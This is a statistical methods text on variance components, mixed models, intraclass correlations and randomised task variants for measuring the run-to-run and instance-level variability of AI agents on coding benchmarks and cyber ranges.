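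If the residuals are normal, the run variance also has an exact confidence interval. The sum of squares for runs, 108, divided by the true run variance follows a chi-square distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, and 95% of that distribution lies between 4.40 and 23.34. The 95% interval for the run variance is then 108/23.34 = 4.6 to 108/4.40 = 24.5. As a standard deviation, this is 2.2 to 5.0 steps, which is rather wide even though the run variance is the best estimated of the three variances.

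The other two variances have no equally simple interval. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives an interval from −5.7 to 13.7 for the instance variance, but a variance can't be negative. Lecture notes from Purdue University give an example with the same problem, an interval from −0.05 to 0.08. The ratio of seed variance to run variance does have an exact interval. Here it runs from zero to 3.4, so scaffold seeds might have no effect or might contribute more than three times as much variance as the runs.

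The variance components assumed earlier for the runs that stalled at steps 14 and 22 were 9 for instances, 4 for seeds and 12 for runs, which would give expected mean squares of 56, 20 and 12. With these components, each mean square would still be as low as it was here, or lower, between 24% and 31% of the time. The 24 runs therefore can't rule out an instance variance more than twice the estimate. A different arrangement of 24 runs could estimate the instance variance better.

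### How an estimated variance can be negative

A variance can't be negative, but an estimate obtained by subtraction will be whenever a mean square is smaller than the one below it. In the engineer's data, the mean square was 11.3 for machines and 18.9 for heads. She regarded the machines as fixed, but if they had been a random sample, the estimate of their variance component would have been (11.3 − 18.9)/16, or about −0.5.

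Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571* explains negative estimates with a barley experiment that has two containers per treatment and three plants in each container. In an altered version of the data, the variance between plants in the same container is 2.00. This alone should give the average of a treatment's six plants a variance of 2.00/6 = 0.33, but the variance computed from the container averages is only 0.20. The container averages differ less than expected from the variation between plants, so the estimated variance between containers is negative, at −0.27.

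Negative estimates are common when a component is small, and they usually don't mean the evaluator made a mistake. If the true components in the range experiment were 4, 2 and 9, the estimate for seeds would be negative in about 34% of repeats and the estimate for instances in about 20%. If seeds made no difference, their estimate would be negative in 53% of repeats.

A single unusual run can also cause a negative estimate. Suppose the second run with the first seed on instance 4 had finished the range, scoring 32 instead of 20. The gap between that seed's two runs would grow from 5 steps to 17, raising the mean square for runs from 9 to 20. The mean square for seeds would rise less, from 13 to 19. The seed component would fall from 2 to (19 − 20)/2 = −0.5, even though that seed's mean would have risen by 6 steps. Range scores are prone to this because a model that usually stalls halfway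 may occasionally finish.

The opposite problem is a run in which the agent never seriously tries. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used a one-way analysis of variance to estimate the variance between agent configurations that had at least three completed runs. The researchers found this estimate misleading on its own because some completed runs contained no genuine attempt at the task. They therefore reported how consistently an agent makes a genuine attempt separately from how much its score varies when it does. Selecting runs by their outcome can bias the second measure, so they also reported the variance with all runs included.

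Iowa State University lists two other possible causes of a negative estimate. The variance may differ between groups, which violates the model's assumption of equal variance. Or observations in the same group may be negatively correlated, as when plants in one container compete for light. Two agents running at the same time on an overloaded server could also be negatively correlated, since one would slow down when the other sped up. A negative estimate would then be informative, because an intraclass correlation can be negative even though a variance can't.

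### Truncation and restricted maximum likelihood

The simplest remedy is truncation, which replaces a negative estimate with zero and leaves the other estimates alone. Subtraction gives estimates that are right on average, but truncation makes them too high on average because it raises the negative estimates without lowering any others. In the example with the 32-step run, truncation would give estimates of 3.2 for instances, 0 for seeds and 20 for runs.

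Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, proposed a more consistent method. When the seed mean square is smaller than the run mean square, both are treated as estimates of the same variance and pooled. Here the pooled estimate is (114 + 240)/(6 + 12) = 19.7. The changed score also raised the instance mean square to 31.9, so the instance component is (31.9 − 19.7)/4 = 3.1.

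Thompson derived this from *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), now the standard way to estimate variance components. Maximum likelihood chooses the components that make the observed data most probable. The restricted form uses only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the fixed effects, which in the range experiment means the differences between scores, not their overall level. *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model* (Corbeil and Searle, 1976) showed that REML gives the same estimates as the analysis of variance for several balanced designs, including the nested one. The original 24 scores therefore give 4, 2 and 9 by either method.

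Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the highest-level variance component because it ignores the degree of freedom used to estimate the mean. Here it would divide the instance sum of squares by 6 instead of 5 and estimate the instance component as 2.8 instead of 4. The bias is worst with few groups. In an example with two columns, Corbeil and Searle found that maximum likelihood roughly halved the estimated ratio of column variance to residual variance.

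REML has another advantage when runs are missing. If an infrastructure fault ends one of the 24 runs early and the evaluator excludes it, the design is no longer balanced. The evaluator must then choose among several ways to compute the sums of squares, which can give different answers. REML can use the remaining 23 runs without requiring this choice.

The two methods give different estimates when a subtraction would give a negative result, because REML doesn't allow negative variances. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure* notes that its likelihood methods hold such estimates at zero. This is equivalent to removing the level from the model, and the other components adjust to compensate. In the altered barley data, the container component rises from −0.27 to 0 and the plant component falls from 2.00 to 1.73, so the total stays the same.

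When the instance component is estimated as zero, the software treats the 12 seeds as independent and bases the uncertainty of the mean on 11 degrees of freedom instead of 5. If the instances do differ, the interval may be too narrow. An evaluator should therefore report a zero as "too small to detect in this design" and check the degrees of freedom in the output.

Likelihood methods also need care when testing whether a variance component is zero. A variance cannot be negative, so its estimate can depart from zero in only one direction. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, half of the reference distribution therefore lies at zero, and the other half is the usual chi-square. The evaluator accounts for this by halving the p-value from the ordinary test. For scaffold seeds, the p-value falls from 0.60 to 0.30, close to the 0.28 from the ratio of mean squares.

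### The same two scaffold versions on every instance

Now suppose the same 24 scores came from a different experiment. The evaluator ran scaffold version A twice and version B twice on each of the six instances, instead of using two random seeds per instance. The first two scores in each row of the data table belong to A and the last two to B, so the evaluator can now average down the columns. Version A completed 19.2 steps on average and version B completed 17.2.

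The sums of squares for instances and runs stay the same. The 78 previously attributed to seeds now splits into two parts, as do its 6 degrees of freedom.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 145.3 | 5 | 29 |
| Scaffold versions | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Versions × instances | 54 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Runs | 108 | 12 | 9 |

The third row shows the interaction, which is how A's lead varied between instances. A was 6 steps ahead on instance 1, level on instance 4 and 3 steps behind on instance 3. Some of this variation comes from the runs, so subtracting the mean square for runs and dividing by the two runs in each cell gives an interaction component of (10.8 − 9)/2 = 0.9. With only one run of each version on each instance, the evaluator could not separate the interaction from run variation.

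Scaffold version is a fixed effect, so the analysis estimates the difference between versions instead of a variance component. The instances are random, and A's lead would be different on another six, so the version mean square has to be compared with the interaction mean square. The ratio is 24/10.8 = 2.22, below the critical value of 6.61. The University of Texas at Austin's *Mixed Models* also uses the interaction mean square for the confidence interval. The standard error of A's lead is the square root of 10.8 × (1/12 + 1/12), or 1.34 steps. With 5 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4 steps, so the experiment doesn't establish which version is better.

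The evaluator also can't average away a fixed effect by adding runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about the choice of model, temperature and scoring method. More items, prompts and repeats within a design reduce the random error, but not the effect of a fixed choice. A thousand more runs in version A would not show how the model performs in version B. If both versions are available, reporting the two means side by side is more useful than reporting their average.

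The test for instances requires a choice between two forms of this model. The restricted form requires each instance's interaction effects to sum to zero across the two versions, while the unrestricted form lets them vary independently. Penn State's *The Two Factor Mixed Models* gives the expected mean squares for both. The restricted form tests the instance mean square against the run mean square, and the unrestricted form tests it against the interaction mean square.

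| Form of the model | Instance component | Ratio for testing instances | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | (29 − 9)/4 = 5.0 | 29/9 = 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Unrestricted | (29 − 10.8)/4 = 4.6 | 29/10.8 = 2.69 | 5.05 |

The two variance components are similar, but the difference between instances is significant in only one form. In a Penn State example, where three operators each measured 20 parts twice, the choice of form made almost no difference. The parts varied so much that their variance component was 10.2 in one form and 10.3 in the other. The interaction estimate was −0.14, which the analysts treated as zero.

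Penn State also says that neither form is wrong and that statisticians don't fully agree on when to use each. Oehlert suggests imagining that the same instance comes up again in a repeat of the experiment. The restricted form fits if A's advantage on that instance would be the same as before, and the unrestricted form fits if the advantage would be a new random draw. The same scaffold would presumably do better each time on an instance restored from a snapshot, which supports the restricted form.

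The two forms also define the instance component differently. In the restricted form, it is the variance across instances of difficulty averaged over versions A and B, which suits an evaluator who cares only about those two versions. In the unrestricted form, it is the covariance between two versions' scores on the same instance, which suits an evaluator who wants to know whether networks that are hard for one scaffold are also hard for another. Both forms give the same comparison of A with B.

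## Sixty thousand coding-agent runs and the randomness left at temperature 0

In the constructed experiment, 60% of the variance remained when the instance and the scaffold seed stayed the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the same kind of variation in coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Like intrusion agents, coding agents issue a command, read the result and decide what to do next.

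The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software problems that an agent has to fix, with automated tests to check each fix. The researchers tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. Each of the 12 resulting configurations went through the 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. One pass through the 500 tasks is called a *sweep* here (the paper calls it a run).

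Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved ± standard deviation over ten sweeps for three pairs of configurations, with the lowest and highest sweep in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 (21.4–26.4) | 22.3 ± 1.8 (19.8–25.2) |
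| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 (28.8–32.4) | 20.4 ± 1.0 (18.2–21.4) |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 (61.8–65.0) | 63.8 ± 1.6 (60.6–66.6) |

The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and lower in none. But ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval for Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.6 runs from 1.1 to 2.9, and a test that combines all six pairs gives a p-value of about 0.15. So the data show that a lot of variation remains at temperature 0, but not that temperature 0 makes agents more variable. The clearest evidence of this remaining variation is the gain from retries, since a deterministic agent would gain nothing from trying again. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks with one attempt and 60.3% with five.

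Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore also change the performance they are trying to measure.

### Steady averages over unsteady tasks

A sweep score averages 500 results, so most changes on single tasks cancel out. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

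If task *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of success and the runs are independent, the variance of a sweep score over *N* tasks is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{sweep score}) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The second fraction and the sum together are the average variance within tasks, so multiplying the variance of the sweep scores by 500 gives that average. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, it is 500 × 0.014² = 0.098. The total variance of a single pass/fail result is 0.239 × 0.761 = 0.182, so about 54% of it is within tasks. Over all 12 configurations, the share is about 49%, give or take 13 points, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.5 for runs on the same task.

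A few sweep scores can badly understate the variation between sweeps. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six sweeps of a GPT-4 agent over a 300-task version of the benchmark. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The researchers judged the variance of the average to be relatively low, but noted that results on single tasks could change considerably. With two attempts per task instead of one, the share of tasks solved rose from 17.9% to 23.9%. A second attempt adds a success only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of solving the task in one attempt. The 6-point gain is therefore the average variance within tasks, 0.06, which implies a standard deviation between sweeps of √(0.06/300), or 1.4 points. The six scores were this close together by chance, which would happen about 2% of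 the time with independent runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways of estimating this variance. An evaluator can take the variance of the sweep scores directly, or compute the variance within each task, average over tasks and divide by the number of tasks. Both methods estimate the same quantity when runs on different tasks are independent. But in the paper's example with 100 questions and five sweeps, the first estimate's sampling variance is about 500 times as large as the second's, because it uses only five numbers instead of 500.

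Computing both estimates is still useful, because a large gap between them points to a disturbance shared by every run in a sweep. Such a disturbance, for example a slow model server that day, makes the sweep scores vary by more than the task-level results imply.

### What repeated sweeps leave mixed together

Every sweep used the same 500 tasks, so tasks and sweeps are crossed. The design separates differences between tasks from differences between repeated runs on the same task. Differences between runs include everything that can change when a task restarts: the tokens the model samples, numerical differences in the server, tool behavior, and timing. Each task environment had only one copy, so the study can't measure variation between copies of the same environment.

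Subtracting the variance at temperature 0 from the variance at the recommended temperature does not isolate the contribution of model sampling. The difference is zero or negative in all six pairs, even though sampling affects the output at temperature 1.0.

The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own hardware and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's public service, so a fault in either system alone couldn't explain the overall finding. But because they ran Devstral-2 only through Mistral's service, the study can't show how much of that model's variation came from the service.

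An evaluator who wants to measure one of these sources has to vary it deliberately. To measure the effect of rounding, they could run the same tasks on the ordinary and deterministic versions of the server software that Thinking Machines compared. Anthropic tested memory this way on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If memory had varied from run to run and nobody had recorded it, its effect would have looked like more randomness in the agent.

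Results of range tests may also vary because some scaffolds shorten or summarise the conversation, and two summaries of the same events may keep different details. The scaffold AISI used for its inference-compute experiments does this, but neither scaffold in this study does.

### How early two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the full records of pairs of runs to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Runs at temperature 0 diverge later, but still within roughly the first 1% of the record.

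In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B worked at temperature 0 on Django, a Python web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first then searched a single file, which led to a patch in the wrong place that broke the syntax. The second searched a whole directory, which led to a working fix.

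This example shows how a trivial difference can decide a run's outcome, but not how often that happens. Runs that reach the same result also diverge early, and many differences in wording presumably don't matter. Moving DeepSWE-preview's median split from token 5 to token 56 left its standard deviation between sweeps at 1.0 point. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify early differences, but did not vary task length to test this.

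Amplification is easier to see when tasks depend on each other. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) ran MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0, with and without a diagnostic helper, on a benchmark of web projects with 20 tasks each. An agent that failed a task twice forfeited the rest of the project. The helper stayed off for some kinds of project, so the two runs of those projects were repeats of the same setup. On five full-stack projects (100 tasks), the agent passed 38% of tasks in one repeat and 17% in the other. Over all 20 projects without the helper, the pass rates were much closer, at 34.5% and 31.2%.

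A cyber range whose steps must be completed in order is more like these projects than like SWE-bench. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 20 steps. If the steps are separate tasks, it completes 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the first failure ends the run, it completes 7.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The agent is equally reliable per step in both cases, so a wide spread on a range doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is more erratic than it would be on separate tasks.

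### Why a fixed seed does not hold the environment constant

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but the agent's actions can determine what each number is used for, so two runs with the same seed can have different environments. Suppose a simulated network drops some connections at random, and with a certain seed it drops the seventh. In one run, the seventh connection is an unimportant query that the agent repeats at once. In another, the agent makes one extra request earlier, so the seventh connection carries something the agent needs.

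The evaluator can improve on this by tying random events to the clock or to a particular host instead of the order of requests. A server would then restart at minute 40 in every run, though the effect would still depend on whether the agent had a foothold there, as in AgentCyberRange. Restoring a snapshot has a similar limit, since conditions stay identical only while the agents act identically and the timing matches.

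Fixing the seed also does little to help compare models. Wang calls it brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Two models given the same seed assign different probabilities to each token, so the same random number leads to unrelated choices. Averaging over many runs is more reliable and, unlike lowering the temperature, doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

The feedback between agent and environment also limits what a variance component can mean. Suppose a run can take one of two paths, only one of which succeeds, and that either model sampling or rounding in the server is enough on its own to make the two paths equally likely. With both sources active, the success rate is 50% and the variance of the result is 0.25. Removing either source leaves the variance at 0.25, because the other still makes the choice random. Removing both brings it to zero. The variance therefore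 can't be meaningfully divided into a share caused by sampling and a share caused by rounding.

This would also explain why temperature 0 did so little to reduce the variation between the coding agents' runs. Rounding differences are tiny compared with the randomness of deliberate sampling, but once they change the course of a run, the outcome can differ just as much.

Variance components therefore describe factors that the evaluator assigned or recorded, such as a run's instance or scaffold seed. A seed component of 2 and a run component of 9 mean that scores vary by that much on average between seeds and between repeats with one seed. They don't show how much of what happened inside a run was caused by the scaffold or the model.

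### Data variance and prediction variance

Wang applies the split between and within groups to benchmark questions. He calls the variance between questions *data variance* and the variance within them *prediction variance*, which arises because the model can answer the same question differently. In his theoretical model, a question's chance of a correct answer follows a beta distribution, so prediction variance is exactly half of the total for a single model. The 49% derived from the 12 coding configurations is close to that.

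Prediction variance makes up a larger share of the total when two models are compared on the same questions. Both tend to do badly on the same ones, so much of the data variance cancels in the difference between their scores. The randomness in their answers is independent, so none of the prediction variance cancels.

Suppose two models each solve about 60% of 500 tasks, and their success chances have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. Each model has a total variance of 0.24, with 0.12 from data and 0.12 from prediction. The data variance of the difference between their scores is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.024, but the prediction variance is 0.24, ten times as large. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. Ten runs per task lower it to 1.0 point, but more runs can't bring it below 0.7 points because the tasks are still a sample.

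Wang measured paired prediction noise and paired data noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data was typically less than half of the standard error from prediction. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. On the 164 programming questions of HumanEval, a difference between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

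On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. The coding agents showed no such drop in run-to-run variation at temperature 0. This may be because an agent's many steps give small differences more chances to grow, though the two studies also used different models and temperatures.

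The distinction affects how many sweeps an evaluator needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number per agent from the standard deviation between sweeps, σ, and the difference to be detected, Δ. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These sweep counts apply only to differences on those 500 tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general must also account for data noise. In the invented example, data noise alone gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so even unlimited sweeps would often miss a true difference of 1 point.

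On a cyber range, network instances take the place of questions, and giving both models the same instances should likewise cancel part of the instance variance. But Wang's measurements come from tests scored right or wrong, usually with hundreds of questions. It is still unknown whether run variation also exceeds the remaining instance variance on ranges.

### Intraclass correlations of search agents

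Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs for agents on the 165 questions of GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across GAIA's difficulty levels and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. They ran an agent built for long research tasks only 8 times per question because of the cost, and its ICCs were 0.62 on GAIA and 0.66 on FRAMES.

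The variance within a question again has several sources. The agents searched the live web, an AI judge graded the answers, and a trial that ran longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. A slow search service could therefore make an agent look inconsistent.

The reported ICCs fell as the number of trials rose. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the ICC fell from 0.43 with 2 trials to 0.30 with 64. The researchers concluded that 8 to 16 trials are enough for the easier levels and about 32 for the hardest. Most of the decline comes from their formula. They estimate the variance between questions as the variance of the question averages, but with *T* trials per question, this estimate also includes 1/*T* of the variance within questions. The analysis of variance subtracts this part, and Wang makes a similar correction.

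The size of the bias can be predicted from the 64-trial values, where it is almost negligible.

| GAIA level and model | ICC with 64 trials | Predicted ICC with 2 trials, uncorrected | Reported ICC with 2 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.561 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
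| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.304 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.629 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

The predictions are nearly exact except for GPT-4o on level 3, which has only 26 questions and very few correct answers. This is useful for intrusion tests, where an evaluator may be able to run each instance only twice. With the correction, two runs are enough to avoid the bias, and adding instances makes the estimate more precise.

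The ICC can also mislead about which agent is more consistent. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a large gain in consistency. But their figures imply that the variance within questions was higher for GPT-5, at about 0.09 compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results varied little because it answered only 6.6% of trials correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and varied more from trial to trial, but its ICC was higher because the variance between questions had grown proportionally more. The researchers recommend publishing the variance within questions alongside the ICC.

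## Randomised copies of a task as environment instances

The 60,000 coding-agent runs used only one copy of each task, so they provide no measure of how much copies of the same environment differ. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) produced multiple copies with a program that rewrites the code around a task without changing what the code does. Each rewritten copy, which they call a variant, is an environment instance, and the program defines the population it comes from.

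### How the program draws a variant

The program can make 14 kinds of rewrite. Some are changes a developer might make anyway, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of a condition. Others insert code that never runs, including decoys that contain a keyword from the problem description and so turn up when the agent searches for that word.

For each variant, the program picks three of the 14 rewrites at random. For each rewrite, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so a rewrite may touch anywhere from a few files to nearly all of them. The program always includes the files that a correct fix would change. Within a chosen file, it applies the rewrite to 70% of the places where it fits. In the median task, the rewrites target about 7% of the lines of code.

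The researchers checked each rewrite on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test had the same outcome as before. This is good evidence that the variants behave like the original, but an agent may still find some of them harder.

Let *p_V* be the agent's chance of solving variant *V*. Because the variant is random, *p_V* varies too, with mean μ and variance σ². Even on a fixed variant, a run may succeed or fail by chance, which adds an average within-variant variance of ν = E[*p_V*(1 − *p_V*)]. The total is

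$$\sigma^2 + \nu = \mu(1-\mu)$$

This is the same split as for single runs on fresh networks. Here σ² is the instance component, and ν covers everything that can change when the agent repeats the same variant.

### What the variants did to success rates

The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. It tested four models in two scaffolds, the minimal mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. It ran each combination of model and scaffold 20 times on every original task and once on each of that task's 20 variants, for a total of about 17,000 runs.

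Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The fall was statistically significant in 6, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

The size of the effect depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5. Each figure probably has a standard error of one to two points, so some of the reversals in the ranking may be due to chance, though Qwen's gap between scaffolds is large enough to take seriously. On a single task, 20 runs per condition can detect only swings of about 25 points or more, and only 14 of the 432 task-level comparisons were significant.

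Cost was a more sensitive measure. Among runs that solved the task, the variants raised cost by 4.0% to 22.9% across all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified.

Some agents undid the randomisation. In one run, MiniMax looked through the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and reverted it. Agents did this so often when there were many decoys that Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files the decoys could reach. An agent that reverts the rewrites is working on the original task, so its run pulls the measured effect towards zero. An evaluator who randomises a cyber range should remove any build logs that would show the agent what changed.

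### Why one run per variant gives the most precise mean

Suppose the evaluator has *R* runs and divides them among *N* variants with *K* runs each. The variance of the success rate on one variant, and then of the average over all variants, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_j) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}\right) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

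The last step uses *N* = *R*/*K*. Raising *K* increases the variance whenever the variants differ at all, so *K* = 1 is best. Like the earlier rule to spread runs over many tasks, this assumes that a new variant takes no work beyond its run, which is nearly true when a program makes the variants by rewriting code.

This allocation cannot separate σ² from ν, because with one run per variant the results depend only on μ. Suppose an agent solves the original task 50% of the time, half of the variants 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It then succeeds in about half of its runs on both the original and the variants, so the measured loss is about zero even though the choice of variant largely determines the outcome. Repeats would reveal this, since two runs on the same variant would agree 82% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if every variant had a 50% success rate.

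Variation in difficulty among the variants can also change the mean success rate by itself. Suppose an agent solves the original 90% of the time, and half of the variants are easier and half harder by one unit of log-odds. Its success rates are then 96% and 77%, which average 86%. This is nearly 4 points below the original rate, although the variants are no harder on average in log-odds. Most of the losses in the study are smaller than that, so they could occur because the variants are harder on average or only because they vary in difficulty.

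Repeating each variant reduces precision only a little. Running each variant twice instead of once, with the same total number of runs, multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ICC), which is at most 1.41. The table uses the invented population from the corporate-network example, where half the instances have a 10% success rate and half have a 50% rate (σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.17, ICC = 0.19).

| Division of 20 runs | Standard error of the mean, in points | Can the data separate σ² from ν? |
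|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, 1 run each | 10.2 | No |
| 10 variants, 2 runs each | 11.2 | Yes |
| 5 variants, 4 runs each | 12.8 | Yes |

Ten pairs on one task would still give a very rough estimate of σ². But if Mahmud and colleagues had run ten variants twice instead of 20 once, the same number of runs would have given them 540 pairs over the 54 tasks for each model and scaffold, which is probably enough for a useful estimate of the average σ². Repeating only some of the variants is a compromise that keeps more of the precision.

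Evaluators can also measure the part of the instance variance that two models share by giving both the same variants, even with one run each. If the runs are otherwise independent, any correlation between the two models' results on a task's variants must come from variants that are hard or easy for both. The study doesn't seem to allow this comparison, because the tested model picked the keywords for the decoys, so different models faced different variants.

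### Which features of a range can vary

A network has more features to randomise than a code repository. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of how each is likely to affect difficulty.

| Feature | Likely effect on difficulty | Does restoring a snapshot hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and host names | Small, unless a name gives something away | Usually |
| Credentials | Small if only the characters change, possibly large if their strength or location does | Yes |
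| Host layout | Possibly large, and different for different agents | Yes |
| Background activity | Moderate, since the agent has more to examine | Only the starting state |
| Timing of services and restarts | Largest when runs are close to a time limit | Only partly |
| Defender behavior | Large if the defender can interrupt the agent | No, if the defender is itself an AI agent |

If a feature changes difficulty, randomising it also changes the quantity the test measures. For example, a mean over networks of 10 to 50 hosts does not estimate the mean for 10-host networks, however many runs it includes.

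Even renaming the identifiers in a task's code may make the task harder. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 24 versions of each of 16 small Python security challenges and ran each of 13 model configurations five times on every version, nearly 25,000 runs in all. Models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the versions with new names for all variables, functions and classes, so the researchers concluded that renaming has little effect. But the originals were so easy that a small increase in difficulty would hardly show. In versions with added loops, conditions, functions and comments, the success rate was 64.0% with the old names and 55.7% with new ones. Renaming lowered the average success rate in all six such comparisons that didn't involve heavy obfuscation.

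Names can also hint at what kind of work the agent is doing. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider an agent would choose by default. The test account was called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path, and the agent chose Azure. The developers couldn't tell whether the name had caused the choice. They also found that folder names such as "test" or "poc" (proof of concept) led agents to skip security features. These are anecdotes about coding choices and include no success rates, but a host called "test-server" could plausibly affect an intruding agent too. Random host names should therefore come from a list of neutral words.

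Honarvar and colleagues' results also show how strongly the instance component depends on the population. The table gives the share of pass/fail variance that lies between versions, calculated from the success rates of the 24 versions.

| Versions in the population | Mean success rate | Share of variance between versions |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 56% | 42% |
| The 12 without heavy obfuscation | 87% | 16% |
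| Original, renamed, with misleading comments, and with both | 97% | Under 1% |

These shares come from averages over all challenges and models, so they leave out cases where a version is hard only for some of them. Each version also has only one draw, so the five repeats measure run variation on a single set of new names, and another set might be harder or easier.

In this experiment, 97.9% of failures happened because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. The rewrites mostly gave the agents more work, which pushed some runs over the limit. The differences between versions might be smaller with a larger budget, so an instance component is specific to the token budget as well as the population.

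### Ranges that randomise or repeat their networks

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to assemble and check the largest set of matched networks. The set has 287 attack routes, each crossing three machines in order. Each route appears in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts, giving 1,148 instances. Only the background hosts differ between a route's four networks, so comparing results across those networks isolates the effect of the background hosts.

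All four models' success rates were about 10 percentage points lower in the largest networks than in the smallest. The strongest model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, fell from 60.8% to 50.2%. The researchers' interval for this fall, ±16 points, includes zero, but it is very wide because it uses a bound that assumes almost nothing about the data. An ordinary paired calculation gives about ±8 points even if a route's results in the two networks are uncorrelated, so the fall is probably real.

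The one-hour limit may explain some of the fall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run took 36 minutes in the smallest networks and 64 in the largest, a figure that includes some overhead outside the limit. But GPT-5.6-Luna's success fell by nearly as much, and its median run took only 35 minutes in the largest networks.

A 10-point fall in success rate matters to anyone estimating how dangerous a model is, but it contributes very little variance. The four success rates for Kimi-K3 have a variance of about 0.0016, less than 1% of the total pass/fail variance of 0.247. An evaluator who looked only at variance components might wrongly dismiss network size. It is better to treat a known feature like this as a fixed effect and report the difference it makes.

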